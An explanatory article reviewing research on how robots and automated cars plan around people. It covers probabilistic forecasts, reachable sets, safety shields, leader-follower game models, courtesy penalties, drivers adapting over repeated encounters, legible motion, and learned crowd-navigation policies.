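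They then had a robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while people walked between random destinations. With five people and 21 possible goals, the software made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. The robot was too cautious at first because the forecasts filled most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. But a shopper standing at a shelf can set off briskly, and the forecast rules this out until the camera detects that she has moved.

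Other shortcuts made the robot less careful than its 10% limit on collision probability suggests. Where two people's forecasts overlapped, the software used only the higher probability. If each person had an 8% chance of being in the same spot, the software would use 8%, although the chance that at least one of them is there is about 15%. When the planner found no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept to its previous path.

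Lu and colleagues attribute some near misses to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. With five people, the room held about 0.1 people per square metre. In the Caltech cafeteria, more than half of the runs with an obstacle-model planner were unsafe at three times that density. Faster forecasts let the robot calculate in time, but it still ran out of room in a fairly sparse crowd.

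### What does a 1% limit guarantee?

Fisac and colleagues calculate in advance the furthest that disturbances such as wind could push the drone off its planned path, and the planner keeps a box of that size clear around the drone. For the person's movements, they rely on probabilities from the forecast. Together, these methods guarantee that the chance of a collision stays below the limit if the forecast is right. They note that any such guarantee depends on the model behind it.

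To calculate quickly, the planner also checks each moment of the path separately and uses the highest collision probability it finds as the risk for the whole path. If a path has 20 moments with a 0.9% risk each, the planner records 0.9% and accepts the path. The total risk would be about 17% if the risks were independent, but it is probably much lower, because a person who is clear of the robot at one moment is usually still clear a tenth of a second later. Fisac and colleagues accept that their estimate is optimistic and argue that constant replanning makes up for it.

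Replanning works only while a safe option remains. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021) point out in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* that a path within the limit now can lead to a position from which every path exceeds it. This could happen in the corridor if the robot enters a narrow stretch because the walker will probably turn off, but she doesn't. A limit of zero avoids this problem, but the planner must then allow for the worst case, which usually makes it very conservative.

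The robot's list of goals may also leave out the one a person is heading for. In the drone's third test, people turned back towards the start, which clearly didn't fit either listed goal, so β fell. A missing goal is harder to detect when it lies between two listed ones.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) tested a robot whose software listed two possible goals for a person, who instead walked straight ahead to a third goal halfway between them. Their model allows a standard deviation of 45 degrees around the direction of a goal. If each listed goal is 40 degrees off to one side, a step straight ahead is about two thirds as likely as a step aimed exactly at the goal. Ten steps straight ahead, if the angles stayed the same, would be only about 2% as likely as ten steps aimed at the goal. The forecast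 therefore put most of the probability on the left and right and little on the middle, where the person was walking. In their simulation, the robot drove through the middle and hit her.

That predictor updated its belief about the goals but not its confidence in the model, so the crash doesn't show that updating confidence would have failed. Updating confidence might have been slow to help, though, because no single step was surprising.

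### Reachable sets

A planner can avoid relying on exact probabilities by keeping the robot out of the person's reachable set. The full worst-case set is everywhere she could physically get to in a given time. If she can walk at 1.4 m/s in any direction, it is a circle whose radius grows by 1.4 m every second.

The worst-case set covers any goal the walker might have, listed or not, but it would make the robot freeze even more often. In the corridor example, it would fill the 0.75 m of clearance beside the walker after about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the 95% band.

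Bansal and colleagues try an approach in between. Their software uses the model only to discard actions with a probability below a threshold δ, and treats all the others as equally possible. Walking straight ahead is likely enough to be kept at each step, so the set of likely positions includes the middle. In the simulation, the robot went round her safely, and they showed similar behaviour in a test with one person and a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

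The calculation has to track the software's belief as well as the person's position. If she walked left for a while, the belief would shift towards the left goal, and a sharp turn to the right might no longer count as likely. Bansal and colleagues therefore combine position and belief into one state z, with f(z, u) as the rate at which action u changes it. They then solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of equation that engineers use to calculate how far a controlled system can get:

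∂V/∂τ + max over u of [∇V · f(z, u)] = 0

V depends on the time ahead τ and the state z. It is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. At the start, the set contains only the current state. The equation then moves the set's boundary outwards as fast as the allowed actions permit.

Solving it takes a grid over every dimension of z. With two goals, z has three dimensions, two for position and one for belief, so a grid with 50 points per dimension has 125,000 points. With five goals, belief takes four dimensions, which brings the total to six and the grid to more than 15 billion points. This is still less work than calculating a full probability for every combined state, but the grid's growth is a serious limit in a supermarket, where a person could be walking towards any of hundreds of products.

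The method covers everyone whose actions are all likely given their true goal, as long as the software's current belief also classes those actions as likely. Someone who turns round suddenly may take an action with a probability below δ and step outside the set. Raising δ gives the robot more room to move but makes such misses more common.

Bansal and colleagues used the same equation to calculate how long a robot needs to watch someone before it can trust its model. In their example, a person either walks nearly straight or wanders at random, and the software starts out 90% sure that she is wandering. If she is in fact walking straight, the software needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of that. At 1.4 m/s, she would walk between 4.5 and 16 m in that time. The corridor encounter lasts two seconds, so a robot that begins with strong doubts may still be cautious after she has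 passed.

### Overriding the planner

Another approach, called shielding, lets the planner rely on fallible forecasts but adds a separate safety check. The shield uses a safe set, which contains every combination of robot and human positions and speeds from which the robot can still avoid a collision whatever the person does. Before each action, the shield checks whether any human movement could take the robot and person out of this set if the robot goes ahead. If so, it replaces the action with a fallback manoeuvre such as hard braking.

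A shield's guarantee depends on the assumed limits on the person's movement, accurate sensing, and the robot starting inside the safe set, but not on a forecast of what the person will probably do. In a dense crowd, there may be no safe set to start from.

Overrides also tend to be abrupt and take no account of lost time or comfort. In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) argue that a planner should therefore take future overrides into account. Suppose an automated car can save 5 seconds by overtaking now, but in one case out of five the other driver will drift across and the shield will brake, losing the car 30 seconds. A planner that ignores the shield includes only the 5-second saving in its calculation. Across five attempts, though, the car would save 20 seconds and lose 30, so it would do better to wait until the other driver's intentions are clearer.

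Their planner makes this comparison for several possible futures and accounts for what it will have learned about the driver by then. They tested it in simulations of overtaking and of an intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. On average, it performed at least 16% better than a planner that tried to avoid collisions but did not predict overrides. Both planners had the same shield, so the gain was in efficiency and comfort, not in the number of crashes prevented.

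To simplify the calculation, Hu and colleagues assume that the other driver doesn't react to the robot car. When they added a simulated driver who did react, their planner still did better than the alternatives, but the reactions lowered β. The same could happen in the supermarket if the shopper steps aside for the robot. The software would detect that she had left the direct route to the milk, lower its confidence and widen its forecast around her. The robot might then slow down or stop just as she makes room for it. Confidence updating detects that the forecast is wrong, but it doesn't identify the robot as the cause.

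### People who have not noticed the robot

Some software tries to estimate whether a person is reacting. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues assume that people weigh progress towards a goal against closeness to the robot:

cost = distance from the goal and effort + a × penalty for being close to the robot

The danger awareness coefficient, *a*, is either 0 or 1. The paper uses the symbol β for it, although it has nothing to do with model confidence. A concerned person has *a* = 1 and avoids the robot. An unconcerned person has *a* = 0 and walks as if the robot weren't there, because she hasn't noticed it, doesn't recognise the danger, or thinks the robot should avoid her. This is an agent model, since the forecast for a concerned person depends on where the robot is.

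*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) extends this method to people who also predict the robot's next moves. Its software assumes that half the time people take the action it rates best for them, and otherwise pick any of the 25 possible actions at random. An action that is best for a concerned person but not for an unconcerned one then has a probability of 52% if the person is concerned and 2% if she isn't. If the software starts by giving both types equal probability, seeing that action once raises the probability that she is concerned to 96%.

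This quick conclusion can be wrong. If she steps aside to look at a shelf, the software may class her as concerned when she hasn't seen the robot. If her best action is the same whether or not she is concerned, as it often is when the robot is far away, her movements give the software no evidence of which she is.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore added a warning signal to their simulated self-driving car, which flashes its high beams when the risk of hitting a pedestrian reaches a set limit. If the pedestrian ignores the signal and keeps walking, the car stops. If the pedestrian hadn't seen the car, they run back to the pavement and the car drives on. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues say this improves safety and efficiency, though it may be less efficient for the pedestrian who has to run back. They also assumed in the simulation that the warning works.

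Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested their version on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, which used a laser scanner to track a person's legs. Its software distinguished between a concerned and an unconcerned walker and gave the unconcerned one more room. They report that the robot deviated 62% more from its shortest path for the unconcerned person. Their measure adds up the squared distance between the robot and its goal over time, so delays increase it as well as detours.

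The test conditions were easy for the robot. Its speed was limited to about 0.14 m/s, and its software updated twice a second and planned only two steps ahead. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m between updates. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh describe the heavy computation as the main obstacle to wider use. The computation grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead.

Their rule for avoiding people also has a weakness. The robot keeps half a metre away from any grid cell that the person has at least a 5% chance of occupying. If each of the 25 actions led to a different cell, the half of the forecast that assumes a random action would add only 2% to each cell. The robot would then ignore that half, except where it fell near the more likely cells. A finer grid could make this worse, because it spreads the same probability over more cells.

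The coefficient doesn't distinguish between a child, a person with a visual impairment and someone who refuses to move. This is reasonable for avoiding collisions, because the robot has to do all the avoiding in each case. The differences matter more when the robot decides whether to sound a warning, since a warning may help only some of these people.

### When touching is the task

All these methods try to keep the robot away from people, which is impossible for a robot that helps someone put on a jacket. The armhole is small, so the gripper has to stay close to the arm. Suppose there are 4 cm of room around the arm and the forecast of its position has a standard deviation of 3 cm. A 95% band extends 5.9 cm to each side, which is more than the available room, so the planner finds no path and freezes for the same reason as in the corridor.

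In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) used a broader definition of safety. Their planner, developed at MIT, counts a movement as safe if it avoids a collision or if the resulting impact would be harmless. In the example, the gripper can enter the 5.9 cm band if it moves slowly enough to stay within the contact limits, so a wide forecast slows the robot instead of stopping it.

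The guarantee again holds with high probability when the software is uncertain about how the person moves. Li and colleagues found that the new definition made the robot more efficient in a simulated task and when dressing a real person. They present the definition as a way to combine planners that predict people with controllers that yield on contact.

The definition suits a slow gripper much better than a car, because no impact from a car at normal speed is harmless. What counts as harmless also depends on the person. People who need help getting dressed may have fragile skin or a stiff shoulder, so limits measured on healthy adults could be too high for them. A sleeve that catches on the elbow can also pull on the arm without the gripper touching it.

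Most other dressing systems avoid having to predict how the arm will move by assuming that it stays still. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) notes that this makes it easier to work out where the arm is under the cloth, but makes dressing less comfortable and less natural. Its system learns from demonstrations in which the arm is still, then tracks how the arm moves during dressing.

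## What changes when the robot plans for people's reactions?

A coupled planner has to predict how people will react to each thing the robot might do. Many roboticists base those predictions on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Two players

In Dragan's game between a robot and a person, the state x covers the surroundings and both players. At every step the robot takes an action u_R, the person takes an action u_H, and each receives a reward:

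r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

The parameters θ describe what each of them cares about, such as how much a driver minds losing a few seconds compared with coming close to another car.

Solving this game would mean finding a strategy for each player that is the best reply to the other's. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling people that way. First, the calculation is too large. Second, there are usually several solutions. When two cars reach a junction together, either can go first, and solving the game does not show which solution the other driver has in mind. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

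Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the full game with a simpler one. They assumed that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses whatever is best for her given that plan. This is her best response:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The robot then looks for the plan that gives the best result for itself once she has responded:

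u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_R and R_H are the total rewards over the next few seconds, and u_R and u_H now stand for sequences of actions. For each plan it considers, the car calculates how the driver would respond, then scores the plan and the response together. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game.

The car needs a human driver's reward function to calculate how she will respond. Sadigh and colleagues estimated one from recorded human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make that driving a sensible choice.

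The simplification assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do and does not try to change its plan. A driver who speeds up to close a gap before anyone can use it violates the second assumption.

### A car that expects to be let in

Sadigh and colleagues report that their simulated car merged in front of a human driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. The car's calculation produced them because the driver's reactions increased the car's reward. In the merging example on their poster, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her instead.

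Dragan reports that in tests with people in a driving simulator, the car earned a significantly higher reward when it planned for people's responses than when it treated them as obstacles. She says treating people as obstacles can leave cars unable to merge onto a highway or stuck at four-way stops, which is a form of the freezing robot problem.

The measure was the car's own reward, so the result shows that people reacted in ways that helped the car, but not that the people were better off. People in a simulator also know that they are in a driving experiment, so few are likely to be looking at a phone. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), who criticise the obstacle model, still describe it in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* as physically safe, though defensive and hard for other drivers to read.

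### What is a merge worth?

Suppose a car wants to merge into a gap that is too short unless the driver behind it brakes. A successful merge is worth 10 points, a crash −100 and waiting 0. If p is the chance that she brakes, merging is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

A decoupled planner might take p from recordings of that stretch of road, where one driver in ten is braking at any given moment. It uses 10% whatever the car does, so merging is worth −89 and the car waits for as long as the traffic stays heavy.

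A coupled planner estimates how often drivers brake when a car moves in front of them. If the estimate is 99%, merging has a value of 8.9 and the car merges.

Suppose this driver is distracted and would brake only 80% of the time. The coupled planner still uses a forecast of 99%, so it calculates the value of merging as 8.9 and merges. The true value is −12, because one such merge in five ends in a crash. The decoupled planner made the better decision by not merging, even though its forecast of 10% was much further from the truth.

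The car breaks even by moving if the probability that the driver yields is 100/110, or about 91%. An agent model can let a car move when it would otherwise wait forever, but above the break-even point the car still relies on the driver to yield. An overconfident agent model is more dangerous than a crude obstacle model because its errors make the car move when it should wait.

The break-even point also depends on the penalty for a crash, and a penalty equal to ten successful merges is very low. If a crash scored −10,000 points, drivers would have to brake about 99.9% of the time before merging was worthwhile, so the coupled planner, with its estimate of 99%, would wait too. Checking a figure like 99.9% would require observing thousands of merges, including enough with distracted drivers.

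A better defence of the coupled planner is that the car can usually abandon a merge partway. It can start to move over, see whether the driver slows, and return to its lane if she doesn't. If it gets back safely in 19 out of 20 such cases, merging in front of the distracted driver is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 7 points, and the chance of a crash falls from 20% to 1%. The car can then use its forecast to decide whether to start the merge and a separate check to decide whether to continue.

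### Inching forward

The car could also find out whether the driver is paying attention. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. Its software keeps a set of beliefs about the driver's hidden parameters, such as her driving style or attention level, and plans actions that will clarify them. Sadigh and colleagues' poster gives the reward as

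H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

Here b is the belief, and H is its entropy, which measures the software's uncertainty and is zero when there is none. The first two terms reward the car for reducing that uncertainty, and λ sets the weight given to its ordinary goal.

In the merge example, suppose one driver in five is distracted and the car cannot tell which. The average chance of braking is 95.2%, so merging without checking is worth 4.7 points, but 4.8% of merges end in a crash. Suppose instead that the car first edges towards the lane line, and that attentive drivers visibly ease off 90% of the time and distracted drivers 10% of the time. If the driver eases off, the chance that she is distracted drops from 20% to under 3%, and the car merges. If she doesn't, that chance rises to 69%, and the car waits. Edging first raises the average value to 6.2 points, before subtracting the penalty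 for edging, and reduces crashes to 1.1% of encounters.

A robot may learn less about a person by only watching than by prompting a reaction. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following an autonomous car doing 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, software that only observed her estimated her preferred speed at 19.9 m/s, because she had never had the chance to go faster. Software that spent half the time varying the car's speed to provoke a reaction estimated it at 23.6 m/s.

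*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that active probing significantly outperformed passive estimation and made the car more efficient, and that user studies supported the approach. Wang and colleagues simulated the driver with a standard formula for following the car in front, and the driving style never changed, so their result shows only that the method can recover a fixed preference.

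When a car probes a person to see whether she will react, it also imposes on her. The probe has to be harmless if she ignores it, because the car doesn't yet know whether she will. Creeping half a metre from a standstill can be harmless, but the same nudge at highway speed might make an inattentive driver look up and swerve.

### Crowds and interacting Gaussian processes

A leader-follower game is a poor fit for a cafeteria, where thirty people react to one another as well as to the robot and nobody leads. Trautman and Krause addressed this with interacting Gaussian processes, the method behind the cooperative planner in the Caltech tests.

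A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over a person's whole path, with a most likely position and a spread for each moment. The software starts with one for each person and one for the robot, whose path leads to its goal. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the addition as a set of dependencies between these separate forecasts. In the notation used earlier for the decoupled planner, the joint forecast is

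p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) ⋯ p(f_n | z)

The interaction term ψ is close to zero for any combination of paths in which two walkers, or a walker and the robot, come too close, and close to one when everyone stays apart. Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The robot picks the most probable combination and follows its own part of it until it replans.

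To see what ψ does, suppose a robot and a walker share a corridor with two sides. If they ignored each other, the robot would have an 80% chance of taking the north side, and the walker would be equally likely to take either side. Let ψ be 0.05 if they choose the same side and 1 if they don't.

| Robot | Walker | Without ψ | With ψ, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 40% | 76% |
| South | North | 10% | 19% |
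| North | North | 40% | 4% |
| South | South | 10% | 1% |

The robot therefore keeps north, which raises the walker's chance of going south from 50% to 95% in the joint forecast. The same calculation can get a stopped robot moving again when it faces three colleagues walking abreast, because the forecast now treats it as likely that they will close up and leave a lane.

But the 95% comes from the engineers' choice of ψ, not from anything the walker did. With ψ at 0.5, it would have been 67%. ψ expresses the cooperation assumption as a number, and it is the same for someone who has seen the robot and someone reading her phone. Engineers could fit ψ to recorded crowds, but people may not make room for a robot as readily as they do for each other.

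Other crowd planners still model the interaction as a game. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe work by Turnwald and Wollherr, whose planner searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of collision-free paths in which nobody could do better by changing only their own path. This approach lets people have different goals, but the game can have several equilibria, which is the problem Dragan raised.

### Is this bullying?

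A car that plans using another driver's predicted best response can take advantage of the fact that she will brake to avoid a crash. Sun, Zhan, Dragan and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observing that such planners have started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. A car's selfishness matters much more when it can predict who will give way than when it treats people as obstacles and so stays out of their way.

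Their remedy is to charge the car for the trouble it causes:

C_R = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the car's ordinary cost, C_H is the other driver's cost in the encounter, and C_alt is what her cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ_c sets how courteous the car is. The car incurs a penalty for making her worse off than in the alternative but gets no reward for making her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

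The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wants to make a right turn into the path of an autonomous car coming from her left.

| What the car compares with | What she would have done | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| A road without the car | Turned at once | Slows and lets her go |
| A car that does all it can to help her | Turned at once | Slows and lets her go |
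| A car that keeps doing what it was doing | Slowed down | Goes first |

Under the last comparison, the formula doesn't penalize the car for holding her up, because she would have had to wait anyway. Whether that is rude depends on who has the right of way, which the formula doesn't include.

In simulated merges, a higher λ_c made the car leave a larger gap, and the driver behind braked less. When she was going fast enough, the car merged behind her instead. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across a driver's path and forced her to brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle until she had passed.

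Sun and colleagues then asked whether people drive this way. They took 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, used 100 to learn cost functions with and without the courtesy term, and tested both on the other 53. With the term, the planned paths were much closer to the real ones. This supports the idea that human drivers are courteous, although a driver who leaves room behind her when she merges also lowers her own risk of being hit. The selfish version already included a cost for being near other cars, but that cost may not have reflected this risk accurately.

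Courtesy partly answers the bullying objection, since a car penalized for making someone brake will do it less often. It does not fix an overconfident forecast. In the merge example, suppose the driver loses 3 points by braking and 100 in a crash, and λ_c is 1. A car that expects a 99% chance of braking adds a penalty of about 4 points, values the merge at 4.9 and still cuts in front of the distracted driver. If λ_c were above about 2.2, the car would never merge in front of anyone, attentive or not, and it would be stuck again.

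Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much weight the car should give to courtesy. Learning the weight from human drivers would make the car about as courteous as they are, which may not be good enough. Their car was also courteous to only one person. In one simulation, it backed up to block a third vehicle so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. They suggest that this manoeuvre would probably be impractical on real roads.

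*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) takes a different approach, in which the car maximises the combined reward of both drivers when they need to swap lanes over a short stretch of road. Sun and colleagues considered adding the other driver's whole cost function to the car's objective, but rejected the idea because the car would then be penalised for delays it had not caused and might become too cautious.

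### Influence for someone's own good

A robot can also influence people for their own benefit. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People tend to grasp the mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, and then have to twist an arm or change their grip at the shelf. The robot turns the mug so that the most comfortable grasp is also a good one for putting it down. Like the merging car, it plans for how the person will respond to its action, but its reward is the person's comfort. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) also presents leader-follower planning as a way to move drivers towards safer outcomes.

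Wang and colleagues' second step is harder to judge. Once their car infers that the driver behind wants to go faster than a set limit, it slows down beside a gap in the next lane until she moves over. She can then drive at the speed she wants, but the car got her there by obstructing her, and she would probably call it a bad driver. Wang and colleagues argue that many drivers stay in their lane out of habit unless something blocks them. That may be true, but the driver has no way to tell the car that she was happy where she was.

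Whether such influence is manipulation depends mostly on whose reward the robot maximises and whether the person would object if she knew what it was doing. The best-response equations don't include either of these, so the designer has to supply them.

### Drivers who stop yielding

Even a car designed to make people yield may not succeed for long. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share a simulated road with a leader-follower car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's reward was higher the slower the person drove. It lost 10 points for a collision but modelled the person as losing 100, so it predicted that the person would give way.

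Ten people drove with a wheel and pedals, after practising alone until they reached expert scores. They got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. Another 45 people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. On the highway and at the intersection, they chose to pass more often by the end. At the roundabout, they rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

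These drivers had learned what the car would do, but its model of them had not changed. This mismatch affects safety as well as efficiency. If drivers who once braked 99% of the time now brake 85% of the time, the merge in the earlier example is worth −6.5 points on average, but the car still calculates 8.9. A model that was accurate when the car went on sale can become overconfident as drivers adapt to the car. Real drivers might adapt less than these did, since they rarely meet the same car twelve times in a row and a real crash is more serious than losing points. But they might adapt faster if every car of one make behaves identically.

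As a solution, Sagheb and colleagues propose making the robot harder to predict. They had 11 people walk back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One drone always gave way at the same distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close, to keep people unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away.

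The predictable drone seemed to give way more often over time, but the difference between its early and late crossings was not statistically significant. A drone that backs away less is a success only in terms of its own progress. The study measured who gave way, and people may have done so because they were afraid of being hit.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put the person's learning into the planner's model. Her action depends on the situation s and on her current strategy z, such as driving defensively or aggressively. A further quantity φ describes how her strategy changes in response to the robot:

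a_H = π_H(s, z), next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ), next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

For example, after a car cuts in, one driver hangs back the next time and another, with a different value of φ, accelerates to keep it out. The robot can observe s but has to infer z and φ from the person's behavior, and it chooses actions for their effect on both current and later encounters. The best-response planner is a special case in which nothing carries over from one encounter to the next. Solving the full problem takes so much computation that designers usually have to approximate it. The 2025 paper presents the unpredictable drone from 2022 as one such approximation, so the drone results are not new evidence.

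In a new simulator study, 20 people each drove 60 times with each of three planners. Over 30 encounters, drivers found ways round the leader-follower car and a version that added random noise to its actions. The car with the new planner kept slowing them down on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection, where it also had fewer collisions than the other two. Drivers found this car the least predictable and felt they had to change their own driving the most for it.

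Sagheb and colleagues warn that unregulated influence can do harm, for example if cars that keep cutting in make human drivers more aggressive. They add that a car that always yields can have a similar effect, because people learn to drive aggressively around it. So a robot that models people as obstacles can still influence them, but its planner can't take that influence into account. In principle, the 2025 framework could include a penalty for making drivers more aggressive, but in the driving study the car was rewarded for holding people up.

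### Legible motion

A best-response planner assumes that the person reacts to the robot's plan, but she can see only the robot's movements. Legible motion, which shows people early what the robot is going to do, makes that assumption more accurate.

Suppose a robot and a walker approach each other in the middle of a corridor, and the robot needs to move 0.75 m north over the next 5 m of corridor, before they pass. On the shortest path, it moves north steadily, so after the first metre it has shifted only 15 cm, which the walker could easily mistake for a wobble. If it instead makes the whole shift in the first metre and then drives straight, it travels only 19 cm further, and the walker sees a 75 cm sidestep while she still has time to choose the other side. This could prevent the reciprocal dance without the robot having to predict her movements any better.

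The most efficient path is often not the most legible one, so a planner needs a reason to choose a legible path that is longer. Dragan's group put that reason directly into the robot's objective, so that its movements let people infer its goal, its priorities or even its uncertainty. Dragan would prefer this behavior to follow from solving the interaction problem well, since a robot that plans for people's reactions should benefit from being understood, but that takes more computation. The car that backs up at a four-way stop is an example of a signal that emerged without being written into the objective. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe another approach for crowds, which represents paths as strands of a braid so that the planner can reason about how people and the robot will pass one another.

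Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that the unpredictable drone is the opposite of a legible robot. If people can tell exactly when the drone will give way, they can insist on going first. That delays the drone, but in a hospital corridor or on a pavement it may well be the right result. If the robot's errand is urgent, a marked lane or an agreed rule of priority would get it through without leaving people to guess whether it will avoid them.

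Legible motion helps only people who are looking, so a robot's sidestep doesn't help a blind pedestrian or someone reading a phone. Legible motion can also be rude, as when a car makes it clear that it is about to cut in.

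## Do robots trained on data learn that people are agents?

Engineers who build a coupled planner write down how they expect people to react, but nobody does this for a robot trained on data. Its software is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, and training adjusts the network's numbers until the movements score well. Any model of people is implicit in those numbers. Whether it represents people as obstacles or as agents depends largely on how people behaved around the robot in the training data.

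### A reward and a simulated crowd

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. CADRL, a well-known policy for moving through crowds, is trained to get the robot to its goal as quickly as possible without collisions. The robot practises in a simulated crowd because its errors could hurt real people.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision, which ends the run. Gains and losses both count 10% less for every second that passes before they occur. A walker is in the way. Going round her takes 8 seconds and scores 0.9⁸, or 0.43 points. Driving straight at her takes 6 seconds and scores 0.53 if she steps aside. If she doesn't, the robot hits her after 3 seconds and scores −0.18. Driving straight scores higher on average if she steps aside more than about 86% of the time, so the robot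 can learn to drive at her.

With the same reward and network, a robot learns different behaviour depending on how the simulated people act. If they always dodge, it learns to drive straight at them. If they never see the robot, driving straight at them always ends in a collision, so it learns to go round everyone and implicitly models people as obstacles.

A harsher penalty would raise that threshold, as in the merging example. But in a crowd where everyone always dodges, the robot never collides with anyone, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect what it learns.

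### People who always do their half

According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, most recent studies move their simulated people with a rule called ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), in which each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding each collision. If a robot and a walker have to shift 40 cm apart to pass, ORCA moves the walker by roughly 20 cm and leaves the other 20 cm to the robot. The simulated walker always knows where the robot is and is never distracted. The training data therefore contains only people who do their share to avoid collisions.

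The main alternative in tests by Mavrogiannis and colleagues was the social force model, which moves each person as if other people and obstacles pushed them away. They put robots into crowds of both kinds, where the robot and up to 49 simulated people each had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. One robot had no sensors. Another drove straight towards its goal and stopped whenever someone was within 20 cm.

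In the ORCA crowd, both crude robots, one that couldn't detect people and one that stopped for them, reached their goals faster than a robot running ORCA, at every crowd density. The blind robot did well because everyone else got out of its way. In the social-force crowd, the blind robot had collisions in more than 70% of cases, and the one that stopped for people failed to reach its goal at densities above 0.2 people per square metre. A good score in an ORCA crowd may therefore be a poor measure of how well a robot avoids people.

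Mavrogiannis and colleagues also trained CADRL and several of its successors, once with ORCA and once with the social force model. Policies trained with ORCA were more cautious, while those trained with social forces moved faster and had more collisions. One might have expected the reverse, because ORCA's simulated people reliably dodge, which could teach a robot to be reckless.

This may be because each policy first imitated a demonstrator, either ORCA or the social force model, and then learned by trial and error. A policy could have picked up its caution from the demonstrator rather than the crowd. The experiment shows that the choice of pedestrian model strongly affects the policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of people dodging. The captions describe both crowds as fully cooperative, so the experiment also lacks a case where people ignore the robot.

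The learned policies did poorly in crowds unlike the ones they had trained in, and the crude robot that stopped for people did about as well as the best of them. How crowded these tests were is unclear, because the survey's figures are inconsistent. It gives densities of 0.05 and 0.19 people per square metre for 7 and 28 people, but that many people in a circle with the stated radius of 3 m would give about 0.25 and 1.

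*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* describes its learned policy as naturally accounting for coordination between the robot and people. A policy can learn to coordinate by trial and error, but only in the ways its training crowd coordinates. Learning also doesn't remove the computational difficulty of coupled planning. If seven agents each choose among eight directions at 20 moments, they have 8¹⁴⁰ possible joint futures. Mavrogiannis and colleagues expect learned policies to need longer training as a result.

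One suggestion is to make some simulated people inattentive, though not completely, since a robot at the edge of someone's view can still catch their attention. This would teach a robot better than a crowd that always dodges or never does. But the people in these simulations are discs without heads or eyes, so a policy could infer attention only from how they move.

### A pedestrian and a bin in the same place

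Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then use behaviour cloning, which trains it to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The network may therefore contain extensive information about people without having learned to use it when selecting movements.

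Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, tested this with OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter navigation model. They took recordings of a robot travelling along pavements, used image editing to replace pedestrians with static objects in the same places, and compared the paths the model produced. Its speed, clearance and passing side did not differ systematically between people and objects. The size of its detour depended mostly on visual contrast. When the researchers made the same pedestrian stand out more from the background, the model steered further away. A robot using the model might therefore give less room to a person in a grey coat on a grey day than to someone in a bright jacket.

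Simple classifiers could use the network's internal signals to tell people from objects, and to detect an approaching near-collision with about 74% accuracy, but behaviour cloning had not connected those signals to the robot's movements.

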